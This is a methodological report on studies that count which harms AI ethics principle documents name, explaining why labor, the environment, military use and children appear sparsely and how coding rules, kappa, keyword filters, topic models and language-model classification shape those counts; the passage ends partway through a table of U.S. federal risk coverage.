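# Which harms AI principle documents name, and why labor, the environment, military use and children are often missing

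## What AI principle documents are and how their contents are counted

An AI principle document is a published, mostly non-binding text in which an organization states what values artificial intelligence should respect or what harms it should avoid. Governments, companies, professional societies, trade unions and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them since about 2016. Most contain the same few headings, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Labor, the environment, military use and children come up far less often. Researchers have tried to measure this difference, but their results depend heavily on which documents they chose and what they counted as a mention.

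AI principle documents vary greatly in length. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 of them. Microsoft's AI principles were 75 words long, little more than a list of keywords, and Google's were 882. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers, was 108,092 words long. Most studies give each document one row or column in the same table, regardless of length.

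Researchers also differ on which texts count as AI principle documents. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, selected texts that list principles item by item and express their proposers' values, and excluded technical standards and traditional robotics principles. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, used broader criteria and collected 200 documents, including policy frameworks, codes of conduct and practical tools. Even so, 98% of these documents offered guidelines without legal force.

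Four other kinds of text are easy to confuse with principle documents. A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, and the state can enforce it. A usage policy sets out what a company's customers may do with its AI. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. A model specification states how an AI model should behave, and the developer uses it to guide training (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). Researchers sometimes group these texts with principle documents. The 13 supranational instruments sampled in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) include both the EU AI Act, a binding law, and the non-binding AI recommendation of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

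### The publishing wave and the inventories

Most of the documents in the larger counts were published between 2017 and 2019. Corrêa and colleagues dated 129 of their 200 (64.5%) to those years, including 61 to 2018. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 88% of their 84 documents came out after 2016. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a series of scandals may have prompted the documents, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In 2016 journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

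Some of the drop after 2019 is probably because Corrêa and colleagues took their documents mainly from two public inventories compiled during the boom. Most of the texts in these counts predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organization that studies automated decision-making, launched the larger of the two inventories, the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), in 2019. It holds 173 guidelines by its compilers' count. They left out adopted laws because they did not find it useful to compare a company's guidelines with the outcome of a legislative process. They sorted the rest into binding agreements, voluntary commitments and recommendations, based on whether the issuer could enforce them. The project had no dedicated funding and has taken no new submissions since April 2024. Its entries vary widely and include a Hippocratic oath for data scientists,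 carmakers' proposed technical standards for automated driving and a *New York Times* item on ground rules for AI.

The other inventory is Linking AI Principles, a platform that Zeng and colleagues built. It began with 27 proposals and had grown to 90 by the time Corrêa and colleagues used it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) drew on a list of 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, compiled by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston. The Council of Europe keeps a list of nearly 600 documents, which also includes laws and other material.

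These collections overlap a great deal. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Mapping AI Ethics* and found that AlgorithmWatch's inventory includes 74 of the 83 documents they attribute to Jobin and colleagues. Jobin's collection also includes 18 of the 21 documents in an early version of Hagendorff's study. When two of these studies report the same gap, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they largely reviewed the same documents.

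### How a content analysis works

Content analysis means reading a set of documents by fixed rules and recording which topics each one contains. It usually measures coverage, meaning either the share of documents that mention a topic or how deeply they treat it.

Researchers first choose which documents to count. Jobin and colleagues searched four web pages that collect links, then Google (down to the 200th result for each query), then the references in the documents they had found. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, began with 224 candidates and kept 112. Among those they excluded were documents whose subject was too broad, such as data ethics in general, or too narrow, such as self-driving cars alone. Each exclusion can create a gap in the results. Hagendorff acknowledges that a study that leaves out robot ethics guidelines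 will find few robot issues. He and Zeng and colleagues both excluded robotics guidelines, which matters for military use because, as Corrêa and colleagues observe, lethal autonomous weapons are robots.

The next step is to write a codebook, a list of topics with a definition for each. Schiff and colleagues drafted topics after reading a few documents, tested and revised them on two documents, tested them again on two more, and ended with 25. They also kept an open list for anything that did not fit. Jobin and colleagues drew their categories from the text, attaching 3,457 tags to passages and grouping the 1,180 that concerned ethical principles into eleven categories. Zeng and colleagues fixed ten topics in advance, each with a set of keywords, and used software to add words of similar meaning. None of the ten is labor, the environment, military use or children, so their table could not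 show whether the documents covered these areas. Corrêa and colleagues added a new principle midway only if it seemed to turn up more than ten times and did not fit an existing category. This is a sensible way to keep a list short, but it tends to exclude rare topics, which are the ones at issue here.

The researchers then need a threshold for what counts as a mention. Zeng and colleagues set it as low as it can go: one keyword, anywhere in the extracted text, marks the topic as covered. Hagendorff required explicit discussion in at least one paragraph and ignored isolated mentions, except in documents so short that they contain nothing else. Schiff and colleagues used three grades:

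- 0 if the topic is absent;
- 1 if it appears in passing;
- 2 if it has its own section or principle, or if the text develops it in at least two ways out of definition, importance and implementation.

They too allowed for length, so one clear sentence in a one-page code can score a 2. Such allowances are fair to short documents, but they mean the same phrase may earn credit in Microsoft's 75-word document and none in the IEEE's, which has 108,092 words.

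Coding means assigning passages or whole documents to topics. Schiff and colleagues had two people code each document, one of whom coded all of them, and the team spent more than 40 hours settling differences. They used what they call a low-inference approach, assigning a topic only where its keywords appeared or the meaning was unambiguous. A statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counted toward "inequality", but it counted toward "vulnerable populations" only if it named a specific vulnerable group. Corrêa and colleagues divided the first reading among ten researchers and then had one person review all 200 documents. Using a single reviewer makes the coding more consistent, but any quirk in that person's judgment affects the whole table.

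### Checking agreement between coders

The last step is to ask whether two people applying the same codebook get the same answers. Raw percentage agreement flatters them, because two coders who tick boxes at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

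Suppose two coders read 100 documents and note whether each one mentions the environment.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 80 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 documents, so pₒ = 0.90. Each says yes to 15, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = (0.15 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85) = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. For a topic that appears in about half the documents, with 45 joint yeses, 45 joint noes and ten disagreements, raw agreement is still 90%, but pₑ falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappa is lower for the rare topic because most of the agreement on it consists of easy noes. Of the 20 documents in which at least one coder found the environment, the two agreed on only ten. A high overall agreement rate is therefore least reassuring for harms that few documents name.

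Two coders can agree on a mistake, so a high kappa, which measures their agreement, doesn't show that their coding is correct. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related kind of document. It coded non-binding guidance on AI in schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. Its two coders agreed 86.3% of the time on 28 yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.73, which is "substantial" by a common convention. After the coders had settled their differences, the team applied the codebook with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as a further check. The model's answers conflicted with 145 of 1,080 entries, and on review the researchers changed 60 of them, or about one entry in 18 overall.

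Gornet and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71, using a variant for more than two coders. This measures how well the coders agreed when screening and labeling documents, so it doesn't show how reliably they identified any particular topic.

### One sentence under two rules

Take an invented line from an invented company: "Our AI systems should contribute to societal well-being." Does the company cover labor?

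Under a strict rule, a sentence covers labor only if it refers to work, jobs, wages or something similar, so a coder enters a zero for a sentence that mentions only well-being. Under a loose rule, a sentence covers labor if its words could plausibly include labor. Losing one's livelihood is bad for well-being, so a coder using this rule enters a one for the same sentence. If the document contains nothing else about labor, the two coders will disagree about whether it covers labor, even though both read it correctly.

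The loose rule is poorly suited to finding gaps. By the same reasoning, the sentence also covers the environment, children and war, since all of them affect well-being, and if one vague phrase covers everything, the rule cannot detect an omission. The strict rule can miss a harm that the drafters had in mind but described in unexpected words, and it ignores what they might reasonably say the phrase implies. It is still the better rule for finding which harms the documents name, as long as readers don't take a count of zero as proof that the drafters were indifferent.

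The invented sentence would also fall under different headings in different published codebooks. Jobin and colleagues put "well-being" under beneficence and have a separate heading, sustainability, for nature and energy. Zeng and colleagues use "well-being" as a keyword for "humanity". Hagendorff has a single row for "common good, sustainability, well-being", so a tick there may have nothing to do with the environment. This has already caused confusion. Corrêa and colleagues write that only 4% of Hagendorff's documents cite sustainability, but in the preprint, Hagendorff (2019) ticked the row that includes sustainability for 15 of 21 documents. The 4% seems to come from a different row, on hidden costs such as data labeling and energy, which has one tick.

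### Four kinds of absence

A blank or a low score in one of these tables can stand for several different situations.

The simplest kind of absence is silence, where the text contains nothing on the topic. Silence is an omission only if the document could reasonably have included the topic. Unlike a charter for all uses of AI, the radiologists' joint statement on AI in their field, which is in both AlgorithmWatch's inventory and Jobin's sample, has no reason to discuss autonomous weapons. What is reasonable can also change. Hagendorff excused the guidelines for leaving out artificial general intelligence because he thought it was purely speculative, but that judgment is now outdated.

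A passing mention is a word or clause that the drafters never develop, such as "jobs" in a list of things AI will change. Zeng and colleagues would count the topic as covered if the word were on their list, Schiff and colleagues would score it 1, and Hagendorff would leave the topic's table cell empty if the document were long.

Absorption occurs when a particular harm is included in a broader principle instead of being named separately. Drafters sometimes do this, as in the line about societal well-being. Corrêa and colleagues found that "human-centeredness" often served as a catch-all for whatever people value. Researchers sometimes do it too. Jobin and colleagues have no labor heading among their eleven, although some of the documents they reviewed discuss the subject. They found that documents invoking solidarity did so mostly in connection with the labor market, and they list a call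 for accountability over job losses under the heading of sustainability.

A scope exclusion is an explicit statement that a document does not apply to some domain, such as "These principles do not cover national defense." It shows that the drafters considered the domain and chose to leave it out rather than forgetting it. Counting methods record such statements poorly. A keyword search for "defense" would count the sentence as coverage of military use, while a reader looking for a principle on military use would record a zero, as they would for a document that never mentions the subject.

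## What human readers found when they counted the topics

Six studies supply most of the figures people quote about the contents of AI principle documents. Their findings on the most common topics agree closely. They provide much less evidence on labor, the environment, military use and children, mainly because most of the researchers had no separate category for at least one of these areas.

Zeng and colleagues began in 2018 with 27 proposals: 13 from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, ten from companies and four from governments. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) read 36 documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* and grouped their findings under eight themes. Jobin and colleagues covered 84 documents, Schiff and colleagues 112 from 25 countries, and Corrêa and colleagues 200. Hagendorff compared 21 guidelines in the preprint and 22 in the published version.

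In *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), a follow-up written for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena applied the eleven headings they had developed with Jobin to 116 documents.

Zeng and colleagues, the only ones of the six to rely on keyword matching, note that it can't separate different meanings of the same word. A search for "race" matches both "arms race", which is about rivalry between countries or laboratories, and "race" next to "gender", which is about discrimination.

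### Agreement on the most common topics

Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Ienca and Vayena found the same top five in the same order, and they also found no principle that appeared in every document. Hagendorff found privacy and fairness most often, each in 18 of 22 guidelines, followed by accountability in 17.

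When Schiff and colleagues ranked topics by average score, social responsibility came first, followed by transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Corrêa and colleagues had a similar top five. They found reliability, safety and security in 78% of their documents, close to the 80% they report for the study by Fjeld and colleagues.

Coverage drops quickly below the leading topics. In Jobin's sample, privacy ranked fifth, appearing in 56% of documents, while trust ranked eighth at 33% and sustainability ninth at 17%. In the American documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, the sixth most common principle appeared in only 38%.

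This ranking doesn't show which harms drafters feared most. Jobin and colleagues discuss the argument that transparency is a condition for ethical behavior rather than an ethical principle in itself, and suggest this may partly explain why it ranks first. A company can promise transparency to expose discrimination, satisfy a regulator or win customers' trust, and the coder records all three the same way.

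The heading closest to this report's subject is "non-maleficence", the medical ethics term for avoiding harm. According to Jobin and colleagues, harm under this heading mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. They cite eight sources for bodily harm, seven each for discrimination and violation of privacy, two each for psychological and economic harm, and one for emotional harm. These citations may be only examples, but they suggest that most drafters who promised to avoid harm had a fairly narrow set of harms in mind.

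### The four harm domains

The table below shows the share of documents in which each study found each topic. A blank means the study had no separate category for that topic.

| Topic | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Ienca and Vayena (116) | Hagendorff (22) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 87% | 73% | in the top five |
| Fairness | 81% | 84% | 82% | in the top five |
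| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 72% | 73% | 78% |
| Accountability | 71% | 68% | 77% | in the top five |
| Privacy | 56% | 64% | 82% | 68.5% |
| Labor | | | 41% | among the least mentioned |
| Environment | 17% | 17% | | among the least mentioned |
| Military use | | | 36% | |
| Children | | | | above 5% |

The figure for children is a minimum because Corrêa and colleagues required more than ten mentions for each of their 17 categories, including "children and adolescents rights". The table omits three studies whose results don't fit its format. Schiff and colleagues published average scores instead of shares, Zeng and colleagues had none of the four domains on their list, and Fjeld and colleagues worked with broad themes.

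Nine of the sixteen cells for the four domains are blank. Only Hagendorff had a category for military use, and only Corrêa and colleagues had one for children. The claim that "reviews of AI principles" show a neglect of children therefore rests on one category in one study. It may still be true, but these counts give it little support.

The researchers also came across material that does not appear in their tables. Jobin and colleagues mention cyberwarfare and dual use (technology with both civilian and military applications) in their discussion of avoiding harm. Ienca and Vayena write that some of their documents named military use as a main area in need of governance. Neither study counted these documents separately, so a reader who looks only at the tables would conclude that military use never came up.

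**Labor** gets close to average coverage, despite its reputation for being neglected. In Hagendorff's table, "future of employment/worker rights" has nine ticks, compared with an average of ten per topic (220 ticks across 22 topics). It ranks twelfth, well behind privacy. Unemployment isn't among the six least-covered topics in Schiff and colleagues' count, and government documents gave it particular weight.

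Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless found that labor rights were among the least mentioned of their principles, probably because the two studies counted different things. Their category covers the idea that workers should keep their rights when AI mediates or augments their relationship with an employer. Hagendorff's preprint labeled its row "future of employment", and he added "worker rights" for publication. A paragraph predicting job losses and recommending retraining would fit his row much better than theirs. This suggests that many drafters worried about the number of jobs, but far fewer wrote about workers' rights.

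**The environment** has the most consistent figure, at 17% in two studies, though they share a method, two authors and many documents. Jobin and colleagues counted 14 documents under "sustainability", but some of these used the word for peace, fairer societies or data systems whose insights stay valid over time. They also filed some statements that AI should benefit the planet or the environment under beneficence. The true share of documents that name the environment could therefore be higher or lower than 17%. Researchers who used software on larger collections measured it in several other ways.

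Hagendorff counted **military use** in eight of 22 guidelines, which is also close to his average. His category combines the dual-use problem, military applications and the AI arms race, so a guideline that warned against a reckless race could be counted without taking any position on weapons.

### How the rules change the numbers

The count for solidarity depends heavily on how broadly the category is defined. Jobin and colleagues found it in 7% of documents and called it underrepresented, while Hagendorff found it in 50%. Hagendorff's category was "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion", but Jobin's team put inclusion under justice and fairness. Most of Hagendorff's documents were also in the Jobin study, so nearly all of the gap must come from the definitions and from how strictly the researchers applied them.

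The threshold for a mention matters about as much, and the averages that Schiff and colleagues published make it possible to work out the size of the effect. On their scale of 0 to 2, the average document touched on 15.2 of the 25 topics and had an average score of 0.96 per topic, or 24 points in all. If P is the number of topics mentioned in passing (one point each) and S the number treated substantively (two points each), then:

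P + S = 15.2

P + 2S = 0.96 × 25 = 24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives S = 8.8, which leaves P = 6.4. The average document developed about nine topics, mentioned another six or so and left out about ten. With the same texts and codes, counting any mention gives 61% coverage of the topics, while counting only developed topics gives 35%. These averages don't show which topics are mostly mentioned in passing, so the two counting rules could also produce different rankings of the topics.

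Because Hagendorff made allowance for short documents, documents with equal scores can differ greatly in length. The *Beijing AI Principles*, backed by China's science ministry, cover 13 of his topics in 766 words. The *AI Now 2019 Report*, from a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, also covers 13, but in 38,970 words. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how people could abuse AI, covers eight in 34,017 words.

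Besides listing each document's principles, Corrêa and colleagues classified the time frame of the problems that worried its drafters. They put 47% of documents in a class for present-day problems, such as biased or opaque algorithms, and 52% in a mixed class for documents that also raised longer-term effects, such as autonomous weapons, environmental sustainability and labor displacement. The mixed class is broad, and a document could enter it through a remark about elections or education. Even so, its size suggests that more drafters discussed these harms somewhere in the text than turned them into principles. The ranking of principles misses harms that appear only in a document's preamble.

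### The least-covered topics

The six topics that received the least attention in the documents read by Schiff and colleagues were:

- cultural sensitivity;
- artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) and existential threats;
- psychological impacts;
- misinformation;
- the effect of AI on relations between people;
- emotional relationships between people and robots.

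Schiff and colleagues left out documents that were mainly about robot ethics, and they acknowledge that this may be why human–robot relationships scored low. They suggest that psychological and relational harms got little attention because they seemed indirect or subtle compared with privacy, or because the drafters' ethical theories emphasized duties and consequences over relationships. Both explanations are plausible, but the counts aren't enough to test them.

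The low count for misinformation is the most dated result. Schiff and colleagues stopped collecting documents in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Corrêa and colleagues also found truthfulness among the least mentioned principles, and wrote that generative AI had made the discussion in many of the guidelines outdated.

A row at the bottom of Hagendorff's table covers "hidden costs", meaning the labor of labeling data and moderating content, and the energy and materials that AI consumes. It was ticked for one of 21 guidelines in the preprint and two of 22 in the published version. Hagendorff observes that guidelines often promoted AI as a tool for a sustainable society but omitted the waste, energy use and low-paid work involved in producing AI.

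The two ticks for hidden costs belong to the *AI Now 2018 Report* and the *AI Now 2019 Report*, the latter being the only guideline that Hagendorff added for publication. The two ticks for cultural differences belong to two editions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. AI Now and the IEEE account for six of the 22 guidelines, so the full set comes from about 18 separate issuers. Of these, only one discussed hidden costs and one other discussed cultural differences. With numbers this small, a doubling from one to two is meaningless, and a single organization that publishes several guidelines can make a topic look more widely shared than it is.

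Other topics in the table were nearly as rare. Three guidelines covered whistleblower protection and four covered certification for AI products. Outside the table, Hagendorff notes that only the *Montréal Declaration*, from the Université de Montréal, and the *AI Now 2019 Report* explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. In the preprint, he adds that hardly any guideline discussed political abuse, such as automated propaganda and deepfakes, and that none mentioned industry funding for AI research.

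### Testing a claim of omission

Hagendorff's preprint says the most striking omission is that none of the guidelines discusses the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats, but two documents in its own sample do.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the *Asilomar AI Principles* in 2017. One of the 23 principles is that risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, require planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that AI designed to improve or copy itself needs strict safety measures. Zeng and colleagues noticed this concern in 2018 and cited the Asilomar text as a warning about self-improving systems.

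The other is the 2018 *OpenAI Charter*, whose main subject is AGI. It commits the company to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it expresses concern that a race in the late stages of AGI development could leave too little time for safety precautions. It doesn't describe extinction, so it is weaker evidence on existential threats than the Asilomar text, but it does cover AGI and its dangers.

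The claim can't be defended by saying that a one-sentence principle is too short to count as a discussion, because Hagendorff makes allowance for short documents, and the Asilomar text has only 646 words and the Charter 441. He credits the Asilomar principles with 12 topics, an average of one for every 54 words. If single sentences were enough for those topics, a sentence on existential risk should have been enough too. His table also has no row for AGI, so he may never have checked each document for it.

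In the published version, Hagendorff dropped the sentence about existential threats and excused the guidelines for not discussing AGI, though he added that they could have discussed it as a reason to prohibit some kinds of research. But the article still refers to "the fact" that the guidelines don't discuss AGI, which the Charter plainly contradicts.

The more modest claim that few documents took the subject seriously has good support. Zeng and colleagues found that most of their 27 proposals, which included the Asilomar text and the Charter, did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Corrêa and colleagues classed about 2% of their documents as mainly concerned with long-term problems, and they call the lack of attention alarming. Schiff and colleagues found that even the documents that discussed existential threats mostly described them as uncertain or unrealistic, and so not a current priority.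 A count would not show this, because coders mark the topic as present whether a document dismisses the danger or plans for it.

Claiming that no document mentions a topic is therefore much riskier than claiming that few do. One overlooked sentence is enough to refute the claim, and changing the threshold for what counts as a mention doesn't always help. The claim also depends on which documents were sampled. Hagendorff writes that no guideline he examined addressed machine consciousness. IBM's 2017 *Principles for the Cognitive Era* did address it, by denying that such systems would realistically become conscious, but that document was in Zeng's sample, not Hagendorff's.

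### Whose documents, and from when

The later studies' document collections also overlap with earlier ones. Schiff and colleagues checked their collection against Jobin's 84 documents, and Ienca and Vayena screened both Jobin's list and Fjeld's. Agreement between counts is less convincing when the collections overlap. For example, the figure for sustainability stayed at 17% when one team extended its own earlier collection, which is weaker evidence than two teams finding 17% in separate sets of documents.

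Most of the documents come from rich countries, and most of the readers worked in English or a few other European languages. Hagendorff excluded guidelines that were not in English and acknowledges that his selection leans toward the West and North. Schiff and colleagues required an English version or a good translation. Ienca and Vayena could read seven European languages but found no document from an African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues read five languages and found one African document, seven from Latin America and 11 from China, compared with 58 from the United States.

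The researchers believe that the missing countries do have rules and debate. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 members had laws on privacy and data protection, and Mauritius had an AI strategy. A search for AI guidelines would miss much of this material because of the form it took. These studies don't show whether principles written in, say, Nairobi or Jakarta would give more space to data work or mining.

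The age of the documents is a more serious problem. In Corrêa's sample, transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 but was the most cited by 2018. Some of this change may be noise, because the sample probably contains few documents from the earliest years. But if the ranking could change that much in four years, the same counts are a poor guide to documents written in 2025 or 2026.

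*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* reviews more recent material from a neighboring field. It covers 673 studies on medical AI, two-thirds of which appeared after the World Health Organization (WHO) published its guidance on the subject in 2021. The reviewers recorded which of the WHO's six principles each study considered in depth. Inclusiveness and equity came first, at 49% of the studies, followed by transparency at 45% and autonomy at 42%. The last of the six, that AI should be "responsive and sustainable", was considered in depth in 6%.

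This review is useful because it covers research papers instead of guidelines, in one field and mostly from later years. The reviewers had a category for sustainability from the start, and it still came last by a wide margin. Medical researchers may have seen the environment as someone else's subject, and the 6% doesn't measure environmental concern alone because the WHO's principle combines sustainability with responsiveness. Still, the result makes it less likely that the low figures for sustainability are just a product of one shared set of documents from 2018.

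None of these numbers measures how important a topic was to the people who wrote about it. Zeng and colleagues caution that drafters may have considered a topic with low coverage but chosen to emphasize others. Schiff and colleagues removed, merged and renamed several topics after they began coding, which is normal in this kind of work but means that the documents partly shaped the list of topics to count. Close reading could fill some of the gaps that counting leaves, but *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022), which examines 70 documents from 2017 to 2020, notes that systematic studies of that kind were scarce.

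## What software found in larger collections

The largest of the hand counts covered 200 documents. Researchers have since used software to sort one collection of 436 documents and another of more than 1,000. The larger collection consists mostly of American laws and bills, and its documents focus far more on security and privacy than on the environment, job quality or the concentration of power. This fits the hand counts, but software performs worst on rare topics. Figures for the environment range from 0.3% to 71% of documents, depending on the method and the wording of the category.

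### How the methods work

The simplest method is a keyword filter, like the one Zeng and colleagues used. The software marks a document as covering a topic if it contains at least one word, or some higher minimum number, from the researcher's list. The result depends on which words the researcher thought to include. Boritchev and Viard (2023) note in *A formal and computational semantics approach to identifying underexplored topics* that identifying what is absent takes outside knowledge. Someone has to suspect that a topic is missing and then check.

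Filters can miss relevant passages or match irrelevant ones. A list with only "child" and "children" will miss a passage about "minors" or "pupils", so it has low recall, meaning it finds a small share of the relevant documents. A list with "environment" will match "a competitive business environment", so it has low precision, meaning many of its matches are about something else.

Word clustering needs no list of topics. The software groups words that tend to occur near each other, and the researcher then decides what each group is about. Gornet and colleagues used a technique called the Reinert method, which has four steps:

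1. Discard very common words and reduce the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "trained" and "training" both become "train".
2. Cut every text into short segments, in this case of 40 words.
3. Record which words occur in which segments.
4. Split the segments into groups whose vocabularies differ as much as possible, and keep splitting.

Saheb (2024), in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, used a different technique, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities:

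P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | document)

The sum runs over all the topics. If a tenth of a policy is about children's safety, and "child" makes up 5% of the words in that topic, then the topic's uses of "child" account for 0.5% of the policy's words. The software adjusts both sets of probabilities until they best fit the texts. The researcher sets the number of topics, and if the number is low, small subjects merge with larger ones.

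Clustering can miss a subject that many documents mention briefly, because it depends on how much text the subject takes up. Suppose that 20 of the 436 documents that Gornet and colleagues collected each had a 100-word paragraph on children. A careful reader would find that about 5% of the documents cover children, but the paragraphs would total only 2,000 words. About 20% of the documents exceed 10,000 words, so these alone contain at least 870,000 words. The paragraphs on children would equal less than a quarter of 1% of that text, and clustering would probably miss them.

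A language model can classify documents by meaning. The researcher supplies the document, a definition of each topic and a scoring rule, and the model returns a score for each topic. It can usually match "minors" to children and distinguish a business environment from the natural one. It won't score a topic the researcher didn't define. Its mistakes are also more uniform than those of a team of human coders, because a model that misapplies a definition may do so in every document.

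### What clustering showed

Gornet and colleagues built their collection, MapAIE, from 730 candidate documents in earlier studies and inventories. They added none of their own because they wanted to check earlier findings. They dropped 53 documents that they could not access, 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not address AI and its ethics, and 74 that did not recommend anything or were legally binding, technical or purely descriptive. That left 436, of which 360 are also on the Council of Europe's list.

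Four people screened the candidate documents. To check their consistency, three of them re-read a tenth of the documents, about 73, without seeing the first reader's decision. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.712, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.85 because the sample was small.

The software sorted the vocabulary of the 436 documents into six clusters. Two were technical (models and applications), two were regulatory (laws and policies), one was about business and innovation, and one was too generic to label. Gornet and colleagues found no strong discussion of social justice at this scale, although researchers have thoroughly documented sexism, racism and labor inequality in AI.

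They also warn that their methods capture common themes better than infrequent ones. Their example is power struggles, which appear in the documents but which the software left out because the theme was not statistically central.

The study's own results show the same problem with labor. No cluster in the full collection is about work, but repeating the analysis on the 32 documents that matched the study's keywords for solidarity produced a cluster centered on jobs, employment and the economy. The 25 documents that matched "freedom and autonomy" also produced vocabulary about jobs. Some documents did discuss work, but the vocabulary of the rest obscured it in the full analysis. The lack of a social justice cluster is therefore poor evidence that the documents omit social justice.

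A keyword filter found at least one rare subject that had no cluster of its own. A search for "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" matched 7% of the documents.

Saheb studied a smaller set of 57 English-language government policies from 24 countries. LDA produced 19 topics, which Saheb grouped by hand into six themes. One topic was children's online safety, which covered facial recognition in schools, the use of children's data for advertising and recommendations, and exposure to harmful content. This topic emerged without a preset list of categories, whereas only one of the hand counts had a category for children.

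A few long documents on online safety would be enough to create the topic on children, so the topic does not show that many governments wrote about them. Saheb does not report how many of the 57 documents mention children. With fewer than 19 topics, the software might have grouped the subject under data protection.

None of the 19 topics was devoted to the environment, employment or military use. Ecological sustainability came up in a topic on the common good and democratic values. Work came up mainly in a topic on training people to build AI ethically, along with a remark that automation would probably harm less educated workers most. Saheb found these mentions, which the topic labels don't show, by reading the passages around the words.

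### What a language model found in laws and policies

The largest project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to classify over 950 documents by the risks they address. Its researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. An update in April 2026 brought the total to more than 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

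The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts on AI. Most are not principle documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping, describes them as predominantly proposals by American public authorities, most of them federal. The results therefore show which AI risks American lawmakers and officials write about, but they provide little evidence about company principles or other countries.

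The researchers had the model score each document on 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3 requires the document to set out measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

### How well the researchers tested the model

CSET reports that the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after looking at cost, consistency and whether people and models agreed.

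Six documents are too few to test a model on rare risks. Environmental harm appears in 38 of 684 federal documents in AGORA, or 5.6%. If the six test documents had been a random draw from that group, the chance that none of them mentioned environmental harm would be:

(1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.71

About seven in ten such tests would contain no example of environmental harm. A test would need 53 random documents to have a 95% chance of including even one. The test may have been adequate for common subjects such as security, but it can't show that the model reliably recognizes environmental harm.

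*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes a more extensive check on a similar task. Its authors labeled 300 harms reported in the news by hand, using the seven broad headings under which the MIT group arranges its 24 risks. They then compared their labels with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model's F1 score was 0.90 out of 1. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

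The score averages the F1 for each of the seven headings, so a rare heading counts as much as a common one. The result is a good sign for language models in general, but one heading combines socioeconomic and environmental harms, so the score doesn't show how well the model separates pollution from unemployment.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has reported two errors in its model's results. Its earlier results page, the *AI Governance Map*, withdrew the finding that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, because the model had applied the category incorrectly. The later page, the *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses documents collected up to March 23, 2026, warns that the model tends to record coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. It adds that the team is relying on spot-checks until it completes a systematic validation study.

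### Which risks came first and last

In the full collection, the most covered risks were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered, starting from the bottom, were:

- AI welfare and rights;
- risks from several AI systems interacting;
- the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort;
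- the centralization of power;
- environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact shares for the federal part of the collection. It covers the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The table shows some of the results. The middle column includes the documents in the right-hand column.

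| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 (10.4%) |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (26.9%) | 48 (7.0%) |
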